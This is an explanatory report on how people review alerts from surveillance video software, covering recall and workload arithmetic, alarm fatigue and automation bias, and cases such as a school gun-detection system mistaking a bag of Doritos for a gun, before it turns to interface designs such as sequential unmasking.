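share caught from the shortlist = software's recall × reviewer's hit rate

An operator who watches 10 views, 5% of the total, and notices half of the events in them catches 2.5% of all events. Six operators watching different views catch 15%. One reviewer working from a software shortlist catches 54% if the software flags 60% of events and the reviewer recognizes 90% of those.

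These figures are illustrative, but their assumptions about human monitoring are not pessimistic. The assumed 50% share noticed matches what Donald's participants achieved when watching was their only task. Ten views is well above the four at which performance begins to decline, and six people for 200 cameras is generous compared with one person for 175.

A reviewer who checks only the software's alerts can't catch events the software misses. If its recall is 60%, she will miss 40% of the events even if she makes no mistakes. Recall is zero for any kind of event the software isn't set to detect, so she will catch none of those. For example, if a control room installs software for abandoned bags and intrusions and then moves all its staff to checking alerts, it loses whatever chance it had of noticing a man who collapses on a bench.

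With these assumptions, six people watching screens would do better than one reviewer only if the software's recall fell below about 17%. The comparison is closer if events are concentrated in a few places and the staff know where. If the 60 views that six operators watch contain 80% of all events, the operators would catch 40%, and the reviewer would need software with a recall above 44% to beat them. Events could easily be this concentrated in a town where most of the trouble is outside three nightclubs. To work out which method would catch more, a control room needs the software's recall on its own cameras, which is hard to get.

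### Too many alerts for one reviewer

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer has time for every alert. If the software sends 100 alerts an hour and each takes 30 seconds to check, she spends 50 minutes of the hour on them. At 120 alerts an hour she has no time left, and any further alerts go unchecked.

This limits how far a control room can raise recall by lowering the software's threshold. The pairs of recall and alert rate in the table below are invented, but they follow the usual pattern, in which recall rises more and more slowly as the number of alerts grows. The reviewer has a 90% hit rate, and when she can't check every alert, the ones she checks are no more likely to be correct than the rest.

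| Recall | Alerts per hour | Share she can check | Events caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20 | 100% | 13.5% |
| 40% | 50 | 100% | 36% |
| 60% | 100 | 100% | 54% |
| 75% | 200 | 60% | 40.5% |
| 85% | 400 | 30% | 23% |
| 95% | 800 | 15% | 12.8% |

The six people watching screens catch 15%, more than the reviewer catches in the first or last row of the table. The software finds too little in the first row and sends the reviewer too many alerts in the last. The setting with the highest recall gives the worst result in the table, so buyers need suppliers to tell them the number of alerts an hour as well as the recall.

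Two reviewers could check all 200 alerts in the fourth row and would catch 67.5% of events, while four could check the 400 alerts in the fifth row and would catch 76.5%. If the town would employ six people anyway, the fair comparison is six watchers against six reviewers, which favours the shortlist by a wide margin as long as the software can detect the events that matter. Sorting the alerts by score would also help a single reviewer if real events tend to get higher scores.

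Delay becomes a problem before the hour is full. Alerts don't arrive evenly spaced. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly 30 seconds, the standard formula for the average wait in a queue is

average wait = (share of time busy × time per alert) / (2 × share of time free)

At 60 alerts an hour, the average alert waits 15 seconds before the reviewer opens it. At 100 an hour it waits 75 seconds, and at 110 it waits 165. A man climbing a fence may be out of sight by then, even though she is keeping up with the work. Real events also take longer to review than false alerts. If she spends five minutes following someone from camera to camera while alerts arrive at 100 an hour, about eight more will be waiting when she returns to the queue.

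### When most alerts are false

Reviewers can also neglect correct alerts. *Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after too many false alarms. Hospital staff experience it with bedside monitors. In camera review, reviewers with alarm fatigue would take longer and longer to respond to alerts, or close them after a glance.

Skipping alerts is risky if the reviewer can't tell which ones to skip. In the French trial, 21 of 270 alerts called for a response. A reviewer who picked 21 alerts at random to examine properly would, on average, include fewer than two of those.

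She may also look at every alert and still dismiss real events because she has come to expect none. Näsholm and colleagues describe an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner that shows this *low-prevalence effect* in a simulated luggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Part of this shift is sensible. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best β, the likelihood ratio a reviewer should require from the picture, rises from 1 at a prevalence of 50% to 9 at 10% and 99 at 1%. But a missed weapon is usually far worse than an unnecessary search, and a reviewer who demands more evidence only because she has seen a long run of harmless clips may demand far too much.

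The low-prevalence effect hurts screen watching more than shortlist review, because real events are much rarer in raw footage than in a queue of alerts. If Wolfe's miss rates held for camera footage, which is not a safe assumption, a reviewer would catch 84% of the alerted events when one alert in ten was real and 70% when one in a hundred was. If the machine flagged 60% of all events, she would catch about 50% or 42% of the total, still well above the 15% that six watchers catch in the example. Low prevalence alone therefore wouldn't make shortlist review worse than screen watching, but it could if the reviewer were also overloaded.

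Hillstrom and colleagues cite a literature review by Wickens and Dixon which suggests that an aid that is right less than 70% of the time is worse than none. This threshold is easy to misapply to alerts. In the example of abandoned bags at a station, the software's precision was only 20%, far below the threshold. But it also correctly raised no alert on 9,890 of the 10,000 clips, so it made the correct decision on 99.1% of them, which is far above the threshold. The 70% figure comes from tasks with a different balance of events and non-events, and we can't use it to decide whether a system with a precision of 20% is worth having.

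False alerts may also push a reviewer towards accepting too much. In the face-matching experiment with time pressure, people relied on the system most when they had the least time, and a long queue creates the same pressure. Whether an overloaded reviewer accepts or dismisses too many alerts probably depends on the effort and blame attached to each answer. She has a reason to dismiss an alert if that takes one click and passing it on means a phone call and a form, but she has a reason to pass everything on if her employer blames her for every miss and never for a wasted patrol. This is a guess, but it would be simple to test by changing the form.

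The average accuracy of all alerts can also mislead a reviewer when cameras differ in quality. Suppose 200 of the 270 alerts came from one badly placed camera and none of them were relevant. All 21 relevant alerts would then be among the other 70, so 30% of those would call for a response. A reviewer who had learned to expect about 8% of alerts to be right would be too suspicious of the good cameras. Turning off or recalibrating the bad camera would help her more than any reminder to stay alert.

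### Events that trigger no alert

In the main example, 40% of events never reach the shortlist, and the reviewer can catch almost none of them by watching other cameras in her spare time. With 100 alerts an hour, she has ten spare minutes. If she spends them watching 10 of the 200 views as well as a full-time operator would, she catches fewer than two in every thousand events this way.

Omission errors become even more common if operators who notice something odd wait for an alert before acting, like the radiologists who waited for a prompt.

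The alert log doesn't show these errors. A manager who looks only at the log will see every false alert and may conclude that the main problem is too many alerts. Raising the alert threshold would reduce the false alerts in the log but increase the number of events that nobody sees.

Keeping some people on the screens is one answer. If one of the six staff reviews alerts and the other five watch 10 views each, the five would catch 12.5% of events by themselves. Assuming that what they notice doesn't depend on what the reviewer catches, the two groups together catch

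1 − (1 − 0.54) × (1 − 0.125) = 59.75%

So the five watchers add less than six percentage points. Four reviewers working with the lower threshold and 400 alerts an hour would catch 76.5% of the events that the software is set to detect, but none of the others, of which the five watchers would still catch one in eight. Judged only by the number of events caught, the mixed arrangement is better only if more than about 57% of the events that matter are of kinds the software isn't set to detect.

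That threshold is sensitive to the reviewers' hit rate. If alerts on the lower setting were mostly false and the hit rate fell from 90% to 70%, reviewers would catch 59.5% and lose their advantage. Events also differ in importance. If the list leaves out the rare event a town fears most, the town might reasonably pay for people who notice one in eight of the events that aren't on it.

### Notifications based on the operator's gaze

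Software can also support operators by tracking where they look. Scantracker, a prototype from researchers at Université Laval and the company Thales, follows an operator's gaze and displays three kinds of notification. One marks a camera the operator has neglected, another appears when she watches the same camera for too long, and the third suggests resting with her eyes closed for ten seconds when her eye movements indicate falling vigilance.

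None of these notifications indicates that anything on the screen is suspicious, so they don't give the operator a verdict to agree with, and they don't limit her to a list of events. However, she still has to notice the event herself once she looks.

Marois and colleagues describe a similar tool, EyeFrame, which put a red frame around neglected panels while people supervised 4 to 10 semi-autonomous agents in a search-and-rescue exercise. People rescued more targets with it, particularly when they supervised more than six agents. When Tremblay and colleagues tested Scantracker in a simulated control room with eight camera feeds and six displays, people spent less time on visual search but did not detect more incidents. People may already notice incidents such as a fire or a fight fairly well on six displays, and a video wall with 60 cameras leaves more room for improvement.

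Marois and colleagues tested Scantracker on a wall of screens at the operations centre of Quebec City's airport. Of the ten operators who volunteered, four wore a mixed-reality headset that showed the notifications over their view of the real screens, and six worked as usual. They completed 25 sessions of about an hour each.

The study didn't measure whether anyone detected more, because security rules kept the researchers from intervening in the work. Instead, they asked the operators for their opinions. Perceived workload was similar in both groups. On a scale of 1 to 10, the users rated the usefulness of the notifications for neglected cameras at 4.0 on average, compared with 3.6 for the vigilance notifications and 2.3 for those about staying on one camera. Participants in an earlier laboratory study had given them 7.0, 5.0 and 5.5. The field averages aren't encouraging, but they are very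 uncertain because there were only four users and their opinions varied a lot.

Operators without the headset rated their own performance at 9.4 out of 10, and those with it at 6.2. The statistical evidence for a difference was very weak, however, and operators were grouped by shift schedule rather than at random. Marois and colleagues suggest that operators with the headset rated themselves lower because the notifications made them more aware of the cameras they were neglecting. Operators who never learn what they missed may have little reason to doubt themselves.

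The operators' comments suggest that the tool might be useful when they are busy with other work, such as answering calls, writing reports and coordinating staff on the ground. One said it made them "more conscious of monitoring the cameras more often" during such work, but another concentrated less well on clerical tasks because they were constantly waiting for the next notification. Another complaint was that notifications about neglected cameras arrived while people were deliberately watching others, which is a new kind of false alert. Marois and colleagues propose showing notifications only when the operator is busy with something else, or setting them up in advance for high-priority cameras. Either change would reduce interruptions, but someone would still need to test whether operators who look at more cameras also notice more of what happens on them.

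## From a reviewed alert to a police response

When a reviewer passes on an alert, it is often a supervisor, a dispatcher or a patrol who decides what to do, and they may never see the footage. Suppose she passes on ten clips in an evening. She thinks two of them are 90% likely to show a real event and the other eight only 15% likely, but she passes on all ten because missing a real event would be so serious. If she is right about the odds, three of the ten are real on average. A dispatcher who receives ten identical messages can't do better than treat each clip as 30% likely to be real, which is twice her estimate for the doubtful clips and a third of her estimate for the clear ones. His estimates will be even less accurate if he assumes that she has confirmed every clip she passes on.

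### How "susp." became "theft"

Something similar happened in a Romanian police database. In *Towards a Sedimentology of Information Infrastructures*, Niculescu-Dincă (2018) describes about 100 hours he spent with a city's local police in the summer of 2010. Patrol officers wrote reports on paper, and office staff typed them into a mapping system.

One report had only "susp." in the details field. The program wouldn't let the clerk continue until she chose an offence from a list, so she chose "theft". She explained that the suspect had probably been searching through bins as an alibi for stealing, and she guessed at his clothes, walk and haircut.

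Niculescu-Dincă later asked another officer to look the suspect up. The suspect was a 14-year-old Roma boy whom patrols had stopped five times for being out late, and only the last of the five entries mentioned an offence. "Obviously, a pickpocket," the officer said. Niculescu-Dincă concludes that the last entry influenced how the officer read the other four.

That is plausible, but it rests on one conversation that the researcher started. The officer might have said the same about a Roma boy with five late-night stops and no mention of theft. The force also told its staff that the database could contain errors. The case does clearly show how the uncertainty disappeared, because the form made the clerk guess and then stored her guess as a fact. Niculescu-Dincă also describes how the Dutch police built risk profiles from live sensor data, and argues that suspicion solidifies as it passes through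 such systems. None of this involved reviewing camera footage, but video software that makes a reviewer pick an event type before passing a clip on could cause the same problem.

### Kenwood High School, minute by minute

Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland uses software from the company Omnilert to search camera images for guns. According to the school system's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in its safety department review every alert and either validate or cancel it. They call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other administrators also receive the alerts, but only for their information.

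On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting for a lift outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. The table combines the school system's timeline with findings by Maryland's inspector general for education, statements from Omnilert, and the lawsuit that the four students filed in November 2026. Items marked "alleged" come from the lawsuit, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, and no court has ruled on them.

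| Time | Who | What they had | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before 7:04 pm | Omnilert's software | A camera image | A possible gun, with 90% confidence (alleged) |
| Within seconds | Omnilert's monitoring team | The flagged image | An alert with the image, a short video and the camera's location |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant | The alert | A cancellation, sent to everyone who had received the alert |
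| 7:17 | The principal | The alert and the video, but by her account not the cancellation | A request for help, with a screenshot (alleged) |
| After 7:17 | The police officer assigned to the school | The principal's message | A call to the local precinct, and the image (alleged) |
| 7:21 (alleged) | Police dispatch | The information from the school's officer | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon |
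| 7:23 | The first officer to arrive | That report | – |

At least six police cars came. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) gives the lawsuit's account of what followed. Eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn, then made all four kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. The officers found no weapon, and one remarked, "It's the Omnilert."

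The principal had opened the alert from a text message on her phone, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on the student's hand this way could miss the text message cancelling the alert, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal told investigators that she had tried to contact safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after the police told her they had cleared the grounds.

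The principal may not have known the procedure either. The school system told investigators that principals had been trained in person before the software went live, but it had no attendance records to prove it. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, citing Ars Technica, reports that she had received no training on Omnilert. Even the school system's spokeswoman first said that the principal had followed protocol, then corrected herself. She explained in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* that administrators should have dealt directly with the central security staff.

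### Biased judgement or failed communication

Most of what went wrong after 7:06 was failed communication. By then three people had correctly rejected the alert, so the software's label had not misled the people whose job was to check it. One of the three was a police sergeant, yet his own department sent cars about 15 minutes later. Ten of the alert's 15 recipients worked for the police department, and they should all have received the cancellation too.

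A screenshot makes this kind of failure more likely because it shows the alert as it looked at one moment, and nobody can cancel a copy that has already left the system. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's related point that the school system loses control over the alert notifications once police are involved.

The students' lawyer, however, says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the principal overrode the cancellation. If so, she made a judgement, because she must have seen her colleagues' verdict and rejected it. The inspector general's version relies on her own word that she hadn't noticed the cancellation, but the finding about the phone screen makes her account believable.

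Her judgement mattered in either case, because she had looked at the enlarged picture and still wanted somebody to respond. She would have learned a great deal from the cancellation. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. If the safety staff wrongly cancelled 5% of alerts that needed the police and correctly cancelled 95% of the others, a cancellation would reduce the chance that an alert needed the police from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900. People could reasonably disagree about calling the police over a 1 in 100 chance, but hardly over a 1 in 1,900 chance.

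The lawsuit describes the other 99% of alerts as false positives. This slightly overstates the finding, because some of those alerts may have been correct but not relevant, such as an alert about a security officer's pistol. Still, the figure shows that the alleged 90% confidence rating could have been of little use in deciding whether to send armed officers.

### The first human check

Automation bias is a more plausible explanation for what Omnilert's monitoring team did. The team looked at the flagged image and forwarded it because, in the company's words, it "closely resembled a gun being held". The company's spokesman told the Banner that the object still looks like a gun to most people, even when they know it isn't one. Allen, who saw the image when the police showed it to him, said it looked like a bag of chips.

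Neither the spokesman nor Allen is a neutral judge, because the spokesman was defending his company's product and Allen knew what he had been holding. A fairer test would show the unlabeled picture to people who had never heard of the case, but Omnilert said its privacy policy prevented it from sharing the image.

The team may also have been deliberately lenient about which images it forwarded. In its reply to the lawsuit, Omnilert said that its system sends trained people images of anything that could be a firearm, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. By that standard, forwarding the image may have been the right decision.

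But in October 2025 the company had said that its team "verified" the image. If the team forwards anything that could be a gun, "verified" means only that a reviewer couldn't rule one out. Such a lenient first check is safe only if everyone who handles the alert afterwards knows how lenient it is. Otherwise, someone told that the image was "verified" could easily think that a human had confirmed the weapon.

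Omnilert and the school system both said that the software had worked properly. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that the superintendent said the program had done what it was supposed to do, which was to raise an alert so that humans could take a look. This defence is reasonable for the software, but it doesn't cover the whole arrangement, because the school system also decided who would receive alerts.

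### From "might not" to "with a weapon"

The principal's message to the school's officer reportedly said that the object "might not" be a weapon. The first officer to arrive was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The school's officer, the precinct or the dispatcher had left out the principal's doubt within six minutes, but it isn't clear which.

She may not have expected an armed response. According to the lawsuit, when the school's officer texted her afterwards that the suspected gun had been a bag of chips, she replied "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking". The students' lawyers cite the exchange as evidence of callousness. Her reply also suggests that she thought she had only asked somebody to check, although she wrote it after learning that nobody had a gun.

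The police department said its officers had responded appropriately and proportionally, given the information they had at the time. The lawsuit alleges that this information included the picture, and that the officers didn't look at it before they drew their guns. If so, they relied on an earlier verdict that they could have checked themselves, much as people do in automation bias. But they got the verdict from colleagues rather than a screen, and people in the Maryland face-matching experiment followed labels just as readily when they believed a human had supplied them. Officers who think they are driving towards a gunman also have little time to study a photograph.

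Allen's grandfather questioned whether the principal would have called for help if the boys, who are all black, had been white. The inspector general found no bias in the software. The published reasoning is that the software doesn't consider race or gender, and that it reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. This doesn't answer the grandfather's question about the principal, and it doesn't fully rule out bias in the software. A detector that isn't given anyone's race could still raise more false alerts about darker-skinned people if, for instance, it has trouble distinguishing a dark object from a dark hand. To find out, someone would have to compare its false alert rates for students of different races under similar cameras and lighting.

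The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that executive staff and the police train twice a year. The school system agreed. Two days after a staff safety meeting in November 2025, police searched another of its schools, Parkville High, after Omnilert reportedly flagged a gun there, but found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database. Staff may have followed the procedure correctly and still been unable to rule out a gun, so the search alone doesn't show that the training had failed.

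### Company analysts and a clarinet

ZeroEyes, a Pennsylvania company that sells gun detection for existing cameras, has its analysts check every detection before it alerts a school or the police. In December 2025, a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into a "code red" lockdown after the system flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. Jacobs concludes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the human check apparently failed.

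In Florida, the human review that was supposed to stop false alerts let one through, whereas at Kenwood the verdict was correct but people later in the process never saw it. The Florida school had good reason to take the alert seriously because it was paying for a service in which a person had already looked at the picture.

Automation bias could explain the analysts' mistake, but the picture itself may have been misleading. The principal told parents there had been no threat, and asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school. She seems to have believed the student was holding the clarinet like a gun. If she was right, someone who saw the same picture without an alert might have made the same mistake.

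The analysts' working conditions still leave them open to bias. In Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, ZeroEyes explains that their screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun, and that they never see a live feed. This protects students' privacy, but it also means that everything an analyst sees has already been classified as a gun, and that she can't watch the student walk out of the music room with an instrument case. Undark adds that systems of this kind supposedly take less than five seconds to go from capturing the image to sending officers, which leaves hardly any time to think of an innocent explanation.

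The company also says it runs no risk of bias based on skin colour, because it doesn't use facial recognition or store biometric data. As with Omnilert, however, software can have unequal error rates without identifying anyone.

A ZeroEyes executive told KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, that the company had sent about 4,000 alerts to clients across the United States so far in 2026, and that more than 160 of them had led to police apprehensions. These unaudited figures imply that about 4% of alerts ended in an apprehension, but that percentage can't be used as the system's precision. The company says that an apprehension doesn't necessarily mean an arrest, so an incident like the one at Kenwood, in which the police handcuffed four unarmed teenagers, might count as one. An alert could also be correct without an apprehension, for example if the person had left or was carrying a gun legally.

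Some of the 4,000 may also have been mild warnings. A member of the security team at a Las Vegas school that uses the system told KTNV that staff hear about anything "somewhat suspicious", although the school had never had a real activation. Judging the analysts would require knowing how many detections they rejected and how many of those they accepted turned out to be guns. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 guns, but that figure includes fake ones.

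Buyers don't necessarily have better information. The Florida school district pays $250,000 for its subscription and gave reporters no figures on confirmed threats. Omnilert's system runs in more than 600 schools. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who has studied gun detection, told Undark that nobody yet knows how well such algorithms perform in the real world.

Even a very lenient human reviewer can't catch a gun that never triggers an alert. Omnilert's software was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 when a student killed a classmate in the cafeteria. It raised no alert because the gun never appeared in view of a camera running the software.

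### Face recognition on London's streets

Police officers who respond to a face-match alert can check it by talking to the person, which an analyst in an operations centre can't do. In live facial recognition, cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and an officer decides whether to approach anyone the system matches. UK forces now scan millions of faces a year this way, and they say that a human always makes the final decision.

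Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray questioned the value of that decision in July 2019, in the first independent review of the Metropolitan Police's trials. According to Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*, they observed a "presumption to intervene", with officers tending to engage the people the system picked out even when those people were not the ones on the watchlist.

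The trials provide evidence from real police work, which the laboratory experiments can't, but they had no comparison group of officers who saw the same faces without an alert. An officer may stop someone after a doubtful match because she thinks a short conversation is the quickest way to check it, not because she believes it. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often the matches are wrong and how much harm a mistaken stop does, mostly to the person stopped.

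A wrong match can do serious harm if officers don't let the conversation change their minds. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, was on his way home from a volunteer shift in Croydon when officers stopped him because of a wrong match. They held him for almost 30 minutes, repeatedly demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. Those documents were better evidence of who he was than a resemblance between two pictures. If the officers had only wanted to check the match, they should have let him go much sooner. Their behaviour is consistent with anchoring on the first verdict, though one stop can't show how common this is.

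An alert also changes an officer's role, according to a 2021 paper by Fussey, Bethan Davies and Martin Innes. An officer who recognises a wanted man on the street starts from her own judgement, but when the system flags him, she interprets and acts on a suggestion from outside. The paper describes the technology as "framing and priming" suspicion.

The officer also depends on an earlier decision to put the person on the watchlist. Senior officers told a House of Lords committee in December 2023 that they chose watchlist images by generic crime categories, without assessing the threat that each person posed in the circumstances. The list for one deployment at Oxford Circus had more than 9,700 images. The Metropolitan Police's lists have also included missing people and people who may be vulnerable. So even a correct match isn't enough reason for an officer to treat the person as dangerous.

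Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li argued in September 2025 that a match alert alone doesn't give UK police the "reasonable suspicion" they need to detain someone. Officers may ask a matched person questions, but without other grounds the person doesn't have to answer. Thompson's experience suggests that this right may be hard to use.

Fussey, Murray and the criminologist Amy Stevens told the same Lords committee in 2021 that police should monitor how often and in what circumstances officers depart from the system's advice. The number of rejected alerts would be hard to interpret without knowing how many alerts were wrong. If officers act on 90 of 100 alerts, that could reflect careful review if 90 of the alerts are correct. But if only 20 are correct, at least 70 of the people they approach have been misidentified.

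## What to show the reviewer, and when

The officers who stopped Shaun Thompson and the analysts who mistook a clarinet for a gun saw the software's result before making their own judgment. A control room can have reviewers judge the footage before they see the result, without changing the detector. It can also reword the alert, hide the score, leave out the box or show more footage. Which of these helps depends on how the alert misleads the reviewer. It may affect where she looks, lead her to accept weaker evidence, change what she sees in an ambiguous movement, or give her a number that anchors her own estimate. Most tests of these changes come from medical imaging, puzzles and criminal risk assessment, so they are only a rough guide to camera footage.

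### Judging the clip before seeing the reason

The clip opens without an event name, a box or a score, and the reviewer presses "needs a response", "harmless" or "can't tell". The screen then shows why the software raised the alert. She can change her answer, and the system keeps both. Because she makes her first judgement before seeing this information, no label can lower her criterion or affect how she interprets the scene, and she has no score to anchor on, though she still knows that the software selected the clip.

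The "can't tell" button is there because people rarely admit doubt once they have advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 35% to 1%. When people had money at stake, the share still fell from 39% to 7%. A video surveillance prototype in *Beyond the Interface* (2026) has no such button. It sends the user the clip with a yes-or-no question, stores the answer as +1 or −1, and uses it to update the detector. If a false alert persuades the user to say yes, the update reinforces the detector's mistake.

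A wrong suggestion can greatly reduce a reviewer's accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers were accurate 20% of the time and very experienced readers 46% of the time, compared with about 80% for both groups when it was correct.

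Having reviewers judge the footage before they see the machine's alert prevents some of this bias. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested *cognitive forcing functions*, measures that make people think before they can accept advice. In a laboratory decision task, these reduced acceptance of wrong AI advice more than explanations did, and they mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had 316 people solve logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. Some saw the AI's answer at once, and others only after giving their own. Under time pressure, people who saw it at once were faster but accepted more of its wrong answers.

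*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of trauma care, reviews this research and reports that accuracy was similar whether people saw the AI's output from the start or answered first. Those who answered first had probably rejected some good advice as well as bad. Showing the output from the start doesn't guarantee a benefit either. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* found that radiologists were no more consistent when they read scans with an AI's output in view, and that the residents among them gave higher likelihood scores.

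Reviewers who record a judgement before seeing the AI's still shift towards it, but the record shows how far. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts recorded an assessment, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one that was, on average, about halfway between the two. Shifting that far is sensible if the AI is as good as the expert and makes different mistakes, but a bad idea if the AI is much worse.

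Berger (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a stricter arrangement in which nobody revises their judgment. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their shared answer is final, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, which covered fields such as medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation, this did better than giving people the AI's advice. Berger attributes the result to people being bad at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

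For the control room, the main drawback is the extra time. If 60 alerts arrive an hour and each takes 30 seconds to review, adding five seconds per alert would raise the average wait in the queue from 15 seconds to about 25. At 100 alerts an hour, the wait would rise from 75 seconds to more than ten minutes, because the reviewer would have almost no spare time.

She may not need the five seconds, though, if she can judge while the clip is playing. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured patients, each with a countdown, and asked whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The AI's recommendation appeared at the end of the case, when many had already made an initial decision. Their decisions were better than those made without AI and took no longer, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. The reason for an alert could likewise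 appear at the end of a ten-second clip.

### Sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists developed a stricter procedure because context can change how an expert reads the same evidence. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

Under *linear sequential unmasking*, a laboratory releases information in a fixed order. The examiner first studies the mark from the crime scene on its own, notes its features and states how confident she is. She sees the suspect's print only after that. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, the procedure restricts which parts of her first analysis she may then change, and she must document any changes. The FBI moved towards such an order after wrongly matching a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield,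 an Oregon lawyer. *Biased and Biasing* attributes this move partly to an official finding that circular reasoning had contributed to the error.

*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the method to expert decisions in general. The expert starts with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a pathologist, who examines the body before anything else. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) summarises a tool that laboratories can use to apply the method to casework.

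For an alerted clip, the steps could be:

1. The clip plays without an event name, box or score. The reviewer chooses "needs a response", "harmless" or "can't tell", and marks her confidence as low, medium or high.
2. The screen shows the box and a factual event name, and she can replay the clip.
3. She looks at earlier footage and other cameras, and checks facts such as the maintenance schedule.
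4. The screen shows how often such alerts have needed a response at this site, and the score if the control room uses one.
5. She gives a final answer and her confidence in it. If either has changed, she picks a reason: she saw something she had missed, she got new information, or she trusted the software.

The reviewer should wait until the second step to dismiss even an obviously harmless clip, because the box may reveal a small object that she overlooked.

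Recording why a reviewer changed her answer takes one more click, but the final answer alone may not show how the software influenced her. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* had radiology residents reassess mammograms after seeing AI output and explain any changes. They changed the diagnostic category sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves, and sometimes for other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

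A direct test of changing the order found no benefit. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) gave 308 people the case of a fictional sex offender and a standard scale for rating his risk of reoffending. Most had no experience of such work. If used correctly, the scale put his risk below average. Participants then said how closely their own assessment would follow the scale. Some also read details that the scale doesn't use, such as his lack of empathy for the victim.

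| When participants read the extra details | Share who departed from the scale |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| After applying the scale | 72% |
| Before applying the scale | 76% |

Almost everyone who departed from the scale rated the man as more dangerous. The data were about 7.5 times as likely if delaying the details made no difference as if it helped. Without the participants who misapplied the scale, this ratio fell to 2.75, which is only weak evidence that the delay made no difference.

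The experiment tests the order of information better than it tests a recorded first judgement. People in the delayed group had filled in the scale and seen its result, but they hadn't yet committed to an assessment of their own. The researchers still call the expanded method promising in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, their reply to a commentary on the experiment.

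The difference between people who read the details and people who never did was much larger. A control room should therefore never show reviewers irrelevant information, such as the old convictions of a man standing near a bag. Delay makes more sense for information they need.

### Neutral words and reasons she can check

The alert states what the software detected, where and for how long, without guessing at anyone's intentions. "Suspicious behaviour" encourages the reviewer to look for guilt, whereas "person within one metre of fence for 40 seconds" describes something she can confirm or reject. Neutral wording should keep the label from reducing the amount of evidence she needs before reporting something, or from changing what she sees in an ambiguous movement.

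The evidence for this measure is indirect. The experiment proposed earlier, which would put factual and suspicious labels on random clips, would test it much better. Meanwhile, research on explanations offers some guidance, since an event name is a very short explanation.

More explanation isn't always better. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that explanations can make people more likely to accept AI recommendations, even wrong ones. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Mastrianni and colleagues report that explanations can raise clinicians' confidence in an AI system even when the clinicians think the explanations are poor. *Who Does What?* cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of language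 models.

By this standard, "bag arrived 14:02:10, owner left 14:02:45" is a good reason, because the reviewer can jump to both moments and check them in a few seconds. "Movements consistent with reconnaissance" is a bad one, because she would have to judge the whole scene herself to check it, and when she is busy she may just believe it. The reviewer should still see the reason at some point, since the French committee listed unexplained alerts among the features that affected performance.

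Neutral wording slows the reviewer down if it is vague. "Object detected" is neutral but nearly useless. An alert about a possible gun has to include the word "gun", and the most a designer can do to make it neutral is add "unconfirmed".

### Hidden scores and shuffled faces

The score may anchor the reviewer's judgment, so the screen can omit it or show it only after the reviewer has recorded a decision. Stewart and Kukucka suggest both options for face recognition searches and regard omitting the score as the most cautious. They say that showing it later wouldn't necessarily prevent bias, but a log of changes to the decision would make the score's influence visible.

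Withholding scores from reviewers may bring little benefit, because random scores in one experiment changed similarity ratings but not identifications. It could also increase workload, since reliable confidence information reduced workload in the simulated CCTV experiment by Dadashi and colleagues.

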